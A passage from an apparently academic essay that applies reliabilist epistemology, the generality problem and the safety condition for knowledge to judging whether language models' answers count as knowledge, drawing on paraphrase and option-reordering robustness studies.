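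Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson rely on how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief. Jönsson found in experiments that people converge on the same verbs, such as seeing, hearing and speculating, and rarely mention more specific conditions. Most people would probably say that the model answered a question about planets. Nobody would mention an extra space or the order of the options, so all 21 prompts would belong to one type with a reliability of 86%. This gives a definite answer, but someone who has watched the model switch to Saturn may say instead that it was guessing, and the test was supposed to determine whether it was.

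### How reliability collapses into truth

Beebe realised that his three conditions leave too many types standing. If a visual process meets them, so does the same process on Wednesdays. He therefore added a statistical rule. The reliability of a type T is the probability that a belief is true given that T produced it. A feature F is statistically relevant if it changes that probability:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

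The type that counts is the broadest one that contains the particular case and that no relevant feature divides further. The description of Smith's process includes the good light, because light affects how often people identify trees correctly, but leaves out the fact that it is Wednesday, because the day of the week has no such effect.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this rule either selects no type or makes every true belief reliable. To see how with the 21 prompts, suppose the two irrelevant sentences that led to mistakes have more than 12 words each and the other two have fewer.

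| Type | Right answers | Feature that divides it |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 prompts | 18 of 21 (86%) | Kind of change |
| Original, rewordings and formatting changes | 11 of 11 (100%) | None |
| Option reorderings | 5 of 6 (83%) | Whether Saturn comes first |
| Irrelevant context | 2 of 4 (50%) | Whether the added sentence has more than 12 words |

After these divisions, every group contains only right answers or only wrong ones. The broadest undivided type that contains the original prompt consists of all 18 prompts the model got right, so "Jupiter" counts as perfectly reliable. So does each right answer to a prompt with irrelevant context, although the model was right on only half of those prompts. The three wrong answers count as perfectly unreliable.

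If a type contains both true and false beliefs, then "producing a true belief" is a feature that raises the probability of truth to 1, so the type must be divided. The proof therefore doesn't depend on finding a feature such as sentence length.

Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One counts a feature as relevant only if it moves the success rate across a threshold, say 90%. But a type that mixes true and false beliefs still divides. If its rate is below 90%, its true beliefs form a group above the threshold, and if its rate is above 90%, its false beliefs form a group below it. Another repair counts a feature as relevant only if it changes the rate by at least some amount k. If a mixed type has success rate R, the rate is higher by 1 − R among its true beliefs and lower by R among its false ones. One of these differences is always at least 0.5, so the type divides for any k up to 0.5.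 A larger k would ignore even a feature that cut the success rate from 90% to 45%.

They also consider admitting only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. Conee and Feldman had already objected that the process of forming a belief by sight belongs to several such kinds at once, since it is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual.

### Choosing the prompts without looking at the answers

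Beebe drew on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on probability but left out Salmon's restriction against divisions that we can make only by referring to the outcome. If we draw coloured balls from an urn and want the probability of red, we may pick out every third draw, but not every draw of a red ball. The restriction also rules out dividing the 21 prompts into those with right answers and those with wrong ones.

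Dutant and Olsson answer with a careless version of Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is bad, but it usually gives the right result near maples. The phrase "near maple trees" does not specify whether her belief is true, so Salmon's restriction seems to allow it, and her belief then counts as reliable. If someone objects that the phrase does refer to the outcome, we can replace it with "near DNA of a certain chemical type", choosing a type that only maples have. The rule therefore measures how likely this belief was to be true in these circumstances, and favourable circumstances can make that likelihood high even when the believer's method is poor.

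In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa instead allows a narrower type only if it involves a more specific problem, procedure or kind of system. If a type has produced three true beliefs and two false ones, with the same problem, procedure and system each time, we may not divide it. All five beliefs then come from a process that is right 60% of the time. For the planet question, this rule would keep the 21 prompts together, with a reliability of 86%.

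But Kampa also wants a clear view of a duck on a sunny day to justify a belief better than a view through fog, and therefore distinguishes problems partly by their inputs. A model's input is its prompt, so prompts that list Saturn first may count as a more specific problem, which would bring back the divisions that produced the collapse. Kampa could reply that only the input as the believer conceives it matters, so somebody who can't tell mauve from purple has the input "purple". A tester would then have to find out whether the model represents two orders of the options in the same way. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's solution fails on either of two readings, because it makes types far too narrow on one and doesn't tell us what reliabilism implies about particular beliefs on the other.

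The collapse is another reason for a tester to choose the close prompts before she sees which answers are correct. But choosing them in advance is not enough to make the verdict good.

Imagine a second model that always picks the third option. The original question lists Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so this model correctly answers Jupiter. It also answers correctly after every rewording, formatting change and irrelevant sentence, because Jupiter stays third. Suppose a tester decides, before she sees any answers, that only prompts with the options in their original order are close, and that she would apply the same rule to any other question. The model is then right on 15 of 15 prompts, and its answer is safe under the strict version, although it knows nothing about planets.

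Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this either. If she wrote 40 more irrelevant sentences and their length didn't predict the mistakes, she could dismiss the pattern in the first four as a coincidence. But the rule about the order of the options would keep predicting the second model's successes however many new prompts she wrote.

We can say in advance that a model of this kind doesn't know the answer, so a good set of close prompts should include some that reveal this, here prompts that move Jupiter out of third place. This is a reason to count option reorderings as close that doesn't depend on how the model under test performs on them. It follows Lewis's method of starting from a clear verdict and working back to the ordering of worlds by closeness.

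### A broad type with a narrow range

A recent proposal about trusting the output of AI systems leaves the type broad and restricts the range over which reliability is evaluated. Suppose a user can't see a picture and relies on an image-recognition system that labels it "dog". In its designers' tests, the system was right on more than 90% of pictures that weren't in its training data. But it would be unreliable over all possible inputs, because many possible images are nonsense, such as pure static, and it can go badly wrong even on realistic ones. Alcorn and colleagues found in 2019 that a system misclassified 97% of the possible poses of vehicles that it recognised perfectly in ordinary positions, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough.

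If reliability covers all those inputs, nobody could get a justified belief from such a system, which seems too harsh. A narrower process type doesn't obviously help, because the user reads the output and believes it whatever the picture is. The proposal therefore counts successes only among cases that resemble the actual one in two respects.

One way to choose which cases to count is by the content of the belief. If the system reports a hammer, we count the cases in which it reports a hammer and the cases in which it should have. Wong and colleagues found that image-recognition systems do well with teapots, cats and hammers but badly with screens and printers, so a success rate for objects in general would mislead a user who has been told that the picture shows a printer.

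The other is the input, which must lie within some distance of the actual one. The proposal cites as an example a distance that researchers have used for data such as loan applications:

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each variable k, such as age or income, we take the difference between the two applications and divide it by MADₖ, the median amount by which applicants differ from that variable's median. We then add up the results. Without the division, a gap of 5,000 in income would outweigh a gap of 40 years in age.

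The changes must also be plausible. A range of similar faces can include one with a slightly different nose but not one with a third eye. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that gender classification systems were about 99% accurate for white men and about 65% accurate for the group on which they did worst. Under the proposal, the output can be reliable for a white man's face and unreliable for a Black woman's, even though the system and the process type are the same.

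The proposal's defender compares it with Williamson's version of safety, since both concern cases close to the actual one. But the proposal is about justification, not knowledge, so it allows some errors where Williamson allows none, and it would probably cover a wider range of cases.

The restriction to similar contents also helps with the model that replies "Jupiter" to every question about planets, which the safety condition alone doesn't exclude. If we count every nearby case in which the model replies "Jupiter", we include its mistake about the smallest planet. The model that always picks the third option would fail in the same way. This works only if "Jupiter is the smallest planet" is similar enough in content to "Jupiter has the shortest day", and the proposal gives no precise test of similarity.

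The distance is harder to carry over because a loan application is a list of measurements and a prompt isn't, so we first have to decide what to measure. Counting changed characters gives the text rule, and measuring differences in meaning gives the meaning rule, which allows the meaningless string. Requiring changes to be plausible excludes the string but brings in something like the asking rule. The proposal, however, rejects a range set by how people use the system.

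The size of the range is also open. Lyons describes someone who works out products by adding the two numbers, which gives the right result for 2 × 2. If the range is that single product, the method is always right. If the range covers all products of two numbers from 1 to 10, the method is right in one case out of 100. Under the proposal, we must not choose the range by how accurate the process is over it, and the range should be reasonably large but not too large. That rules out a range of one product, but it doesn't settle whether a tester should stop at rewordings or go on to three pages of email.

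A method can succeed throughout even a well-chosen range by luck. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in a district where all the yellow buildings are barns and many buildings of other colours are façades. Her method works there, but her beliefs don't seem justified. The proposal therefore requires reliability that isn't accidental. It suggests that how a process was calibrated, for example by a system's training, can make its success non-accidental, but it leaves a full account for future work.

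This is a serious gap for language models. Suppose that a model's training data contained many tests in which the third option was usually correct, and that the model learned to pick the third option. Its success on a similar test about planets would be no accident, since training explains it, but the model would still know nothing about planets. An account of non-accidental reliability has to exclude cases like this one.

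### How far the parallel with safety goes

In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch (2018) explains that the safety condition has its own generality problem. Lizzie believes that it is raining because her trustworthy roommate Laura has just come in from the rain and told her so. A safety theorist holds fixed the method by which Lizzie formed this belief, but that method can be described in more than one way.

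That method could be trusting testimony, which includes close cases where a less careful person tells her about the weather. Or it could be trusting Laura about weather Laura has just seen, which leaves very little room for error. Williamson accepts, in a reply to Alvin Goldman that Baker-Hytch quotes, that "the generality problem arises for my safety account".

The table compares the two theories.

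| | Reliabilism | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to choose | A process type and a range of evaluation | A basis and a set of close cases |
| If the choice is as narrow as possible | Every true belief is reliable | Every true belief is safe |
| If the choice is very broad | Good and bad answers get the same success rate | A mistake on an unrelated question can make a good answer unsafe |
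| If someone removes cases because they contain errors | Reliability collapses into truth | Safety collapses into truth |
| How much error the theory allows | Some | None for Williamson, some in more distant cases for Pritchard |

The parallel fails in some respects that matter for prompts. A process type either includes a case or doesn't, whereas a similarity ordering ranks cases. Pritchard can therefore say that a mistake after adding a space to the prompt is worse than a mistake after adding three pages of email. A reliabilist who counts both prompts as the same type can't say this unless she adds weights. An ordering also lets a tester report how far the nearest mistake is from the original prompt without choosing a cut-off. But she needs one ranking that covers all the kinds of change, and the four rules for closeness give different rankings.

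Counting more prompts as close can never help an answer pass the strict version of safety, whereas broadening the type can raise or lower the success rate that reliabilism uses. For example, when the model correctly answers a prompt with irrelevant context, the success rate is 50% if the type is answering with irrelevant context and 86% if the type covers all 21 prompts. The tolerant version of safety also uses a percentage, so adding close prompts can raise or lower it too.

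Safety needs both a way of sorting cases and a way of ranking them by closeness. A theorist considers only cases with the same basis, which is a type of process, and then asks which of those cases are close. A tester who wants to exclude prompts that reorder the answer options can therefore argue either that the order is part of the basis, so that the model uses a different type of process when the order changes, or that the basis is the same but the reordered prompt is too distant. Evidence about how the model arrives at its answers bears on the first claim. The second requires an account of closeness, such as one based on how easily the user could have sent the reordered prompt. A complete solution to the generality problem would determine which cases share a basis, but not which of those cases are close.

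Baker-Hytch doubts that any choice of basis works for beliefs that rest on many pieces of evidence. In his example, a historian, Richard, correctly concludes from two chroniclers, a pamphlet and some inscribed pottery that King Alberich freed a people from slavery. Just before Alberich could act, an assassin's bolt had missed him by millimetres. Had it hit him, the slaves would have revolted and escaped, and the surviving tomb inscriptions and monuments would have falsely suggested that Alberich freed them. If Richard's basis is weighing historical evidence, these close worlds make his belief unsafe, although he seems to know. A basis that names his actual sources excludes those worlds, but it is so specific that hardly any other case could share it. The same problem arises when a model answers from a long file of documents, because a tester has to decide whether changing one document changes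 the model's basis.

### Other theories, and whole deployments

Giving up reliabilism may not solve the problem. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that every plausible theory of justification faces it. He says any such theory must allow that a person can be justified in a belief because she knows she reached it by a highly reliable way of reasoning. But her reasoning belongs to indefinitely many types, and a defender of the theory has to explain why the reliability of this type matters.

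The point applies to someone who trusts a model because of its test scores. Suppose she knows that the model gets 95% of astronomy questions right, and therefore believes its answer that Jupiter has the shortest day. Her question is also multiple-choice, about planets, and preceded by a pasted email, and the model may have a different score on each of these kinds of question. Her reason is good only if the astronomy score is the relevant one, whatever theory of justification we hold.

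Dutant and Olsson report that Jonathan Adler and Michael Levin make the stronger claim that the generality problem is an illusion, since the same objection would apply to the processes that scientists mention in their explanations. Conee and Feldman replied that the problem is real and unsolved. Bishop's argument supports the more modest conclusion that the problem is not a reason to prefer other theories to reliabilism, but it doesn't show which type to choose.

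Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026) raises the generality problem for whole deployments of language models. He assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is a model together with the prompts, records, tools and human reviewers active for a task. Its output depends on the original training, later training on human ratings, the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and what an institution does with the result. A description of the process can include or omit each of these.

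Reynolds gives the example of a medical system that looks up records. If we describe it as answering medical questions reliably, we will expect it to do well on questions that need a fresh measurement from a patient, which looking up records doesn't provide. A careful reliabilist would describe it more narrowly, as answering with the help of records. Reynolds accepts that this gives the same verdict as his own account. He thinks his account adds a principled way to choose the description, by identifying the routes through which facts reach the system and how those routes check one another.

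Reynolds also says how his account could fail. Researchers must fix the description before they see the results, and then use it to predict performance on new combinations of tasks and routes. They may not reclassify a route afterwards to save the prediction. If a simpler description predicts the new cases equally well, he can no longer claim that his account has found the right one. So far he has tried the method only on simulated data, which he says can't show that it works for real systems.

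This is a better safeguard against the collapse than Salmon's restriction, because a division that only fits past mistakes will usually fail on new cases. It also gives a tester a way to address a disagreement about types, which the philosophical solutions mostly don't. But it selects the description that best predicts when a system will be right, and Dutant and Olsson objected that a method can have a high chance of being right without being a good method. For the model that always picks the third option, the description "answering with the options in their original order" would predict success on every new prompt of that kind.

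## Experiments that reword the question

There is a strong case for counting a reworded prompt as a close possible world. A faithful paraphrase asks the same question, adds no evidence about the answer and uses words that the user could easily have typed. A single false answer to such a paraphrase therefore makes the original answer unsafe under the strict version of safety, and under Pritchard's version too if paraphrases are among the very closest prompts. The conclusions an experiment can support still depend on how the researchers combine the answers to many wordings and on whether their paraphrases really ask the same question.

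### From one good wording to many

Early tests of factual recall used cloze sentences, which leave a blank for the model to fill, such as "Obama is a _ by profession". In 2019 Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence by hand for each kind of fact and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the blank correctly. Jiang, Xu and colleagues objected in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) that a model might fail only because the sentence was badly chosen. They collected other sentences from Wikipedia and made more by translating sentences into German and back. The language model BERT filled 31.1% of the blanks correctly with the handwritten sentences. Choosing the best single sentence for each kind of fact raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many sentences raised it to 39.6%. The figure was 52.6% when a fact counted as known if any sentence produced the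 right answer.

Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but it completed "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, the correct answer. For the positions that athletes play, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. Some of the better prompts were not paraphrases. For a person's religion, "who converted to" did 60 points better than "is affiliated with", although most people who belong to a religion never converted to it.

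Jiang and colleagues looked for wordings that succeed, to get a better lower limit on what a model knows. Elazar and colleagues (2021) examined consistency, and found that models of that generation often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same factual query. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a model that correctly gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, but gives Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany". Consistency studies are the relevant ones for a safety theorist, who cares about the wordings that fail.

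### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested nine open models from the Llama and Qwen families and four of OpenAI's GPT models on four benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). They used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

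The researchers instructed GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question by changing its structure, such as the order of its clauses, or its tone, such as making it casual or polite. They then discarded every paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked the same thing as the original, and another model, which assesses whether one sentence follows from another, checked that the two implied each other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question remained.

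Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs, and the agreement rates for the other two benchmarks fell in between. The tested models ran deterministically, so random sampling can't explain a change in the answer.

Let rᵢ be the share of the wordings of question i, including the original, on which the model is right. Faghih and colleagues report three measures that we can define with it:

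- **Average accuracy** is the mean of rᵢ over all the questions.
- **Strict accuracy** is the share of questions for which rᵢ = 1, so that the model is right on every wording.
- **Any-wording accuracy** is the share of questions for which rᵢ > 0, so that the model is right on at least one wording.

| Model and benchmark | Any wording | Original wording | Average | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
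| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 49.2% | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 31.0% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 85.7% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 72.2% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 87.6% | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

The table leaves out the two mathematics benchmarks because Faghih and colleagues give conflicting figures for strict accuracy on them. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one of their tables has 70.0% and another 87.2%.

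### Which measure corresponds to safety

Strict accuracy matches the strict version of safety if the close prompts are exactly the wordings that the researchers tried. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, but it answered every wording correctly for only 25.0% of them, so about a third of its correct answers fail the strict version of safety.

This fraction may be too low, because nobody has tried every faithful paraphrase and more wordings can only add failures. It may also be too high, because strict accuracy counts "I don't know" as a failure, while the safety condition counts only false answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases, while its false answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%. So some of the right answers that it didn't repeat may be safe. To find out how many, the researchers would have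 to count the questions that a model answered correctly at first but falsely in another wording.

The tolerant version of safety compares rᵢ with a threshold for each question, so average accuracy doesn't determine how many answers pass. Two models could both average 80% on 100 questions with ten wordings each. If one is right on eight wordings of every question, none of its answers passes a 90% threshold. If the other is right on all ten wordings of 80 questions and on none for the other 20, 80 of its answers pass.

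Faghih and colleagues come closer to the tolerant version by using a majority verdict. They find the label (right, wrong or not attempted) that a model receives most often across the wordings of a question, and compare it with the label for the original. An answer that is right on the original and right by this verdict roughly passes a threshold of one half. A 90% threshold would be much more demanding. With eight paraphrases and the original, a single mistake leaves 89% of the answers right, which is below the threshold, so the tolerant and strict versions agree on any model that always gives an answer. They can differ only with at least one more paraphrase.

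### A steady average with changing answers

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed with rewording: it was 56.6% on the original wordings, 55.8% on average and 56.3% by majority verdict. These overall scores tell us little about the effect of rewording, but we can use the published rates to work out what happened to the 396 questions behind them.

| Original wording | Right by majority verdict | Not right by majority verdict |
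|---|---|---|
| Right (224 questions) | 199 | 25 |
| Not right (172 questions) | 24 | 148 |

GPT-4o lost 25 right answers and gained 24, so its score fell by only one question. Another 16 questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer. In total, the majority verdict differed from the original label on 65 questions, or 16.4%, which Faghih and colleagues call the mismatch rate.

The cancellation was exact for the small model Qwen-3 1.7B. It was right on 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions in their original wording and on 65 by majority verdict, but 22 of the second 65 were not among the first. Its mismatch rate was 23.1%, the highest of the 13 models on TruthfulQA. A developer can rely on the average to estimate how many questions a model will get right, but it doesn't tell a user whether a paraphrase would have changed the one answer she has.

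The gains also count against memorisation as an explanation of the losses. These benchmarks are public, so a model may have memorised the answers in training together with the exact wording of the questions. That could explain why it fails on a paraphrase, but not why it succeeds on a paraphrase after failing on the original. Memorisation may still explain some of the 25 losses. If it does, a safety theorist could say that the model's basis for the original answer was recognising a familiar text, and exclude the paraphrases on that ground. But almost any memorised answer is safe on a basis that narrow.

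Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning, Qwen-3 32B kept 85% of its right answers to TruthfulQA on every wording, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

### What one right answer in nine establishes

Any-wording accuracy is the measure furthest from safety, since a model gets credit for a question even if it answers one wording correctly and eight incorrectly. Faghih and colleagues call it latent knowledge. They argue that a model writing its own answer is very unlikely to be right by chance, because there are thousands of possible answers.

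That argument works if the model has no idea of the answer, but the model may have narrowed the options to a few without knowing which is right. Suppose it has five plausible answers, one of them right, and each wording in effect picks one at random. Over nine wordings, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. The measure rises with the number of wordings, whereas strict accuracy falls.

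In another experiment, they told models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, which should help if a model knows the answer but one wording fails to bring it out. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% right to 41.8%, with hardly any more false answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its false answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it mostly stopped declining and started guessing. A right answer on some wording therefore shows that a tester can elicit the answer from the model, but the model may have guessed it.

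### Hierarchy of needs, ladder of necessities

All of these measures assume that a paraphrase asks the same question as the original. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of rewording on 23 models, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. For the first, they told Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and the technical terms. For the second, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and picked a suitable change, such as from active to passive, which Llama then made.

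On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers school and university subjects, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 percentage points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.64. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a passage of text and is scored on overlap with the correct answer. The synonyms lowered that score by 3.38 points and the grammatical changes by 2.72. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

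Their example suggests another explanation, that the rewording changed technical terms. The original MMLU question says that, according to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, some motives matter more for survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this. The Llama model changed the right option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", despite the instruction to keep technical terms. It also changed "Expectancy-value", another established term in psychology, to "Anticipation-benefit".

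"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and replacing the words in a name with synonyms usually doesn't produce another name for the same thing. For example, "Dark Ocean" isn't a name for the Black Sea. A psychology student who knows Maslow's theory well might hesitate over the new options, but we wouldn't conclude that she had never known the answer. Following Lewis's method of starting from clear verdicts, we should not count the new version as close, at least if the question is what Maslow's theory is called.

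But the question might be which approach ranks needs by importance. In that case "ladder of necessities" describes the right option well enough, and the new version may be the better test. A model could answer the original without understanding the theory, just because "Maslow" and "hierarchy of needs" often occur together in its training data. Changing the words exposes such a model, just as moving Jupiter out of third place exposes a model that always picks the third option. The benchmark doesn't specify which question is meant, so the tester has to decide before she writes the paraphrases.

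The asking rule also counts against the Llama model's version, since hardly anyone would describe Maslow's theory in those words. A German student probably learned it as a pyramid and might easily write "pyramid of needs".

### How much apparent fragility is drift in meaning

Kostić and colleagues report no check on the finished paraphrases, so we have to look in the results for signs that the meaning had changed. One sign is that very different models lost almost the same amount. The eight models that scored at least 80% on the original MMLU questions, including models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points when the questions were reworded with synonyms. We would expect this if the rewording had spoiled roughly one question in ten, but also if the models all depended on the same familiar phrases because they learned from similar text. A direct test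 would be to give both versions of the questions to people who know the subjects and see whether their scores fell too.

The results of *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) make drift the more likely explanation. The study used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, in three ways. It measured how far a model's accuracy fell under the most damaging of the three, and averaged this over the benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.88 points, whereas in Kostić's study the same model lost 9.3 on MMLU. The difference in benchmarks alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, so the paraphrases probably differ too.

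Romanou and colleagues say that a change preserves meaning if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. A judge model found that 99.8% of the sampled changes of all kinds met this standard. But the standard is loose enough to allow replacing "Which planet has the shortest day?" with "Which planet is the largest?", a different question whose answer is also Jupiter. Faghih and colleagues told their judge to check whether the two versions carry the same assumptions and could replace each other in the same context, which excludes this case. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models, because they standardise the language. A small loss may therefore understate how fragile a model is when people reword a question themselves.

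Even careful checks miss some paraphrases that change the question. These errors affect strict accuracy most, because one faulty paraphrase is enough to fail a question. People disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. If each of eight paraphrases had an independent 7.6% chance of changing the question, 47% of the questions (1 − 0.924⁸) would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Many of the faulty paraphrases would still have the same numerical answer, so the effect on strict accuracy is probably much smaller.

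Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that a second judge, GPT-5, also accepted. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%.

| Model | Mismatch rate, one judge | Mismatch rate, two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

They take this as evidence that loose paraphrases didn't produce their results, which seems right for the weaker models. But for the three stronger GPT models in the table, between 28% and 49% of the mismatches disappeared. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, so faulty paraphrases account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

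### Wordings chosen because they cause mistakes

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause false answers. The model was rewarded only if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the paraphrase kept the meaning, and was rewarded more if a question-answering model got the answer wrong. They tested the paraphrases on three sets of factual questions, using only questions that a model had first answered correctly. GPT-5 gave a false answer to a single paraphrase in 4.5% to 9.9% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the version of the paraphraser. When given five paraphrases of a question, it answered at least one falsely in 12% to 26% of cases.

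These mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. On SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of single paraphrases. If every right answer had been equally likely to fail, about 41% of them would have failed on at least one of five paraphrases. Only 26% did, so some answers failed repeatedly while most stayed right on all five. This matters because safety is a property of particular answers.

The method has a weakness that ordinary paraphrasing lacks. Training favours any change of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 overlooks, because subtly changing the question is a good way to produce a "false" answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studied models' choices in dilemmas rather than their factual answers, avoided this problem. It kept a rewording only if two judge models independently accepted it, and nobody selected or repaired rewordings by looking at the tested models'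 answers. A tester needs the same safeguard against Baumann's objection, except that here the danger is keeping a prompt because the model fails on it.

A paraphrase can be close even if a program found it by searching for failures. Some of these paraphrases may be ordinary sentences, unlike the meaningless string of 20 characters, and under the asking rule a paraphrase is close if the user could easily have written it. But because the program searched for failures, a tester can't use 26% as an estimate of how often users' own rewordings would cause a mistake.

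### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, are the newest models in these studies. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points but GPT-5's by 5.66, a larger drop than for any open model they tested. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and Faghih's results for Qwen suggest that it might have been more stable with more reasoning. This evidence is too limited to show whether newer models in general are robust to paraphrase.

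Typing errors such as misspellings and split words hurt both models more, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32, again under the most damaging kind of change. Typing errors matter at least as much as paraphrase for the asking rule, because people mistype constantly and the question usually stays the same. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended tests of typing errors to GPT-5.4, a model released in 2026, but used only 100 questions from each benchmark. In the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 70% when the researchers swapped letters in the questions, even though it reasoned step by step.

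### Whether knowledge requires the same answer every time

Suppose that a model's answer fails on one faithful paraphrase in nine. Whether it still knows the answer depends on what knowledge requires, and Fierro and colleagues looked to philosophy for help. They adapted five definitions to language models:

- a true belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs;
- a justified true belief;
- a basic state that nobody can define in terms of belief;
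- a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth;
- a true belief that helps the believer to make correct predictions.

They credit the third to Williamson, but the safety condition that he also defends is not on the list.

The coherence definition is the most demanding, since it requires a model to believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. A model that answers Berlin to one wording of a question and Hamburg to another would fail, because both wordings concern the same fact. So would a model whose answers about related facts conflict. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it doesn't know, in this sense, that platypuses are mammals. Under the prediction definition it does know, because the belief that mammals don't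 lay eggs is right most of the time. The two definitions differ much as the strict and tolerant versions of safety do, but neither ranks cases by closeness.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Respondents rated statements of the five definitions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
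|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models currently know anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues report no survey question about paraphrases. For brevity, their survey also left out the part of the coherence definition that makes consistency necessary, the requirement to believe whatever follows from a fact. The philosophers' dislike of that definition therefore doesn't show whether they would require a model to answer correctly however a question is worded.

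Researchers also differ on how many wordings a model must answer correctly to count as knowing a fact. Work in the tradition of Petroni's cloze tests requires only one, while some later researchers require correct answers across paraphrases. Fierro and colleagues point out that researchers who edit facts inside a model often count a fact as known before the edit if the model gets it right on one wording, but judge the edit by whether the model gives the new fact across paraphrases.

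The virtue definition, which respondents liked best, resembles Sosa's later appeal to competence and gives consistency a different role. Failing on one odd paraphrase doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the competence, just as mishearing one question doesn't show that a person is ignorant. Frequent failures on ordinary wordings would be strong evidence that the model lacks it. But "ordinary" has to mean something like "of the kind that people use", and paraphrases that a language model writes on request may not qualify.

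## Experiments that reorder the options or change the format

A tester who rewords a question has to check that the new version still asks the same thing, which was the difficulty with the synonyms that Kostić and colleagues used. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question mostly avoids this problem because the words stay the same.

She can also count the variants. A question with n options has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. With four options she can test every close prompt of this kind by trying every order, which is impossible with rewordings.

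Some options change their meaning when they move. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found an option such as "all of the above" or "neither of the above" in 78 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they used. That option is the right answer to 41 of the 78, and it is listed last in 37 of those 41. At the top of the list, "all of the above" refers to nothing, so a tester should leave these questions out.

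### The worst order and the best

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five benchmarks. For each question, they used the right answer to look for the orders of options on which a model did worst and best. They reported gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points between the worst and best scores.

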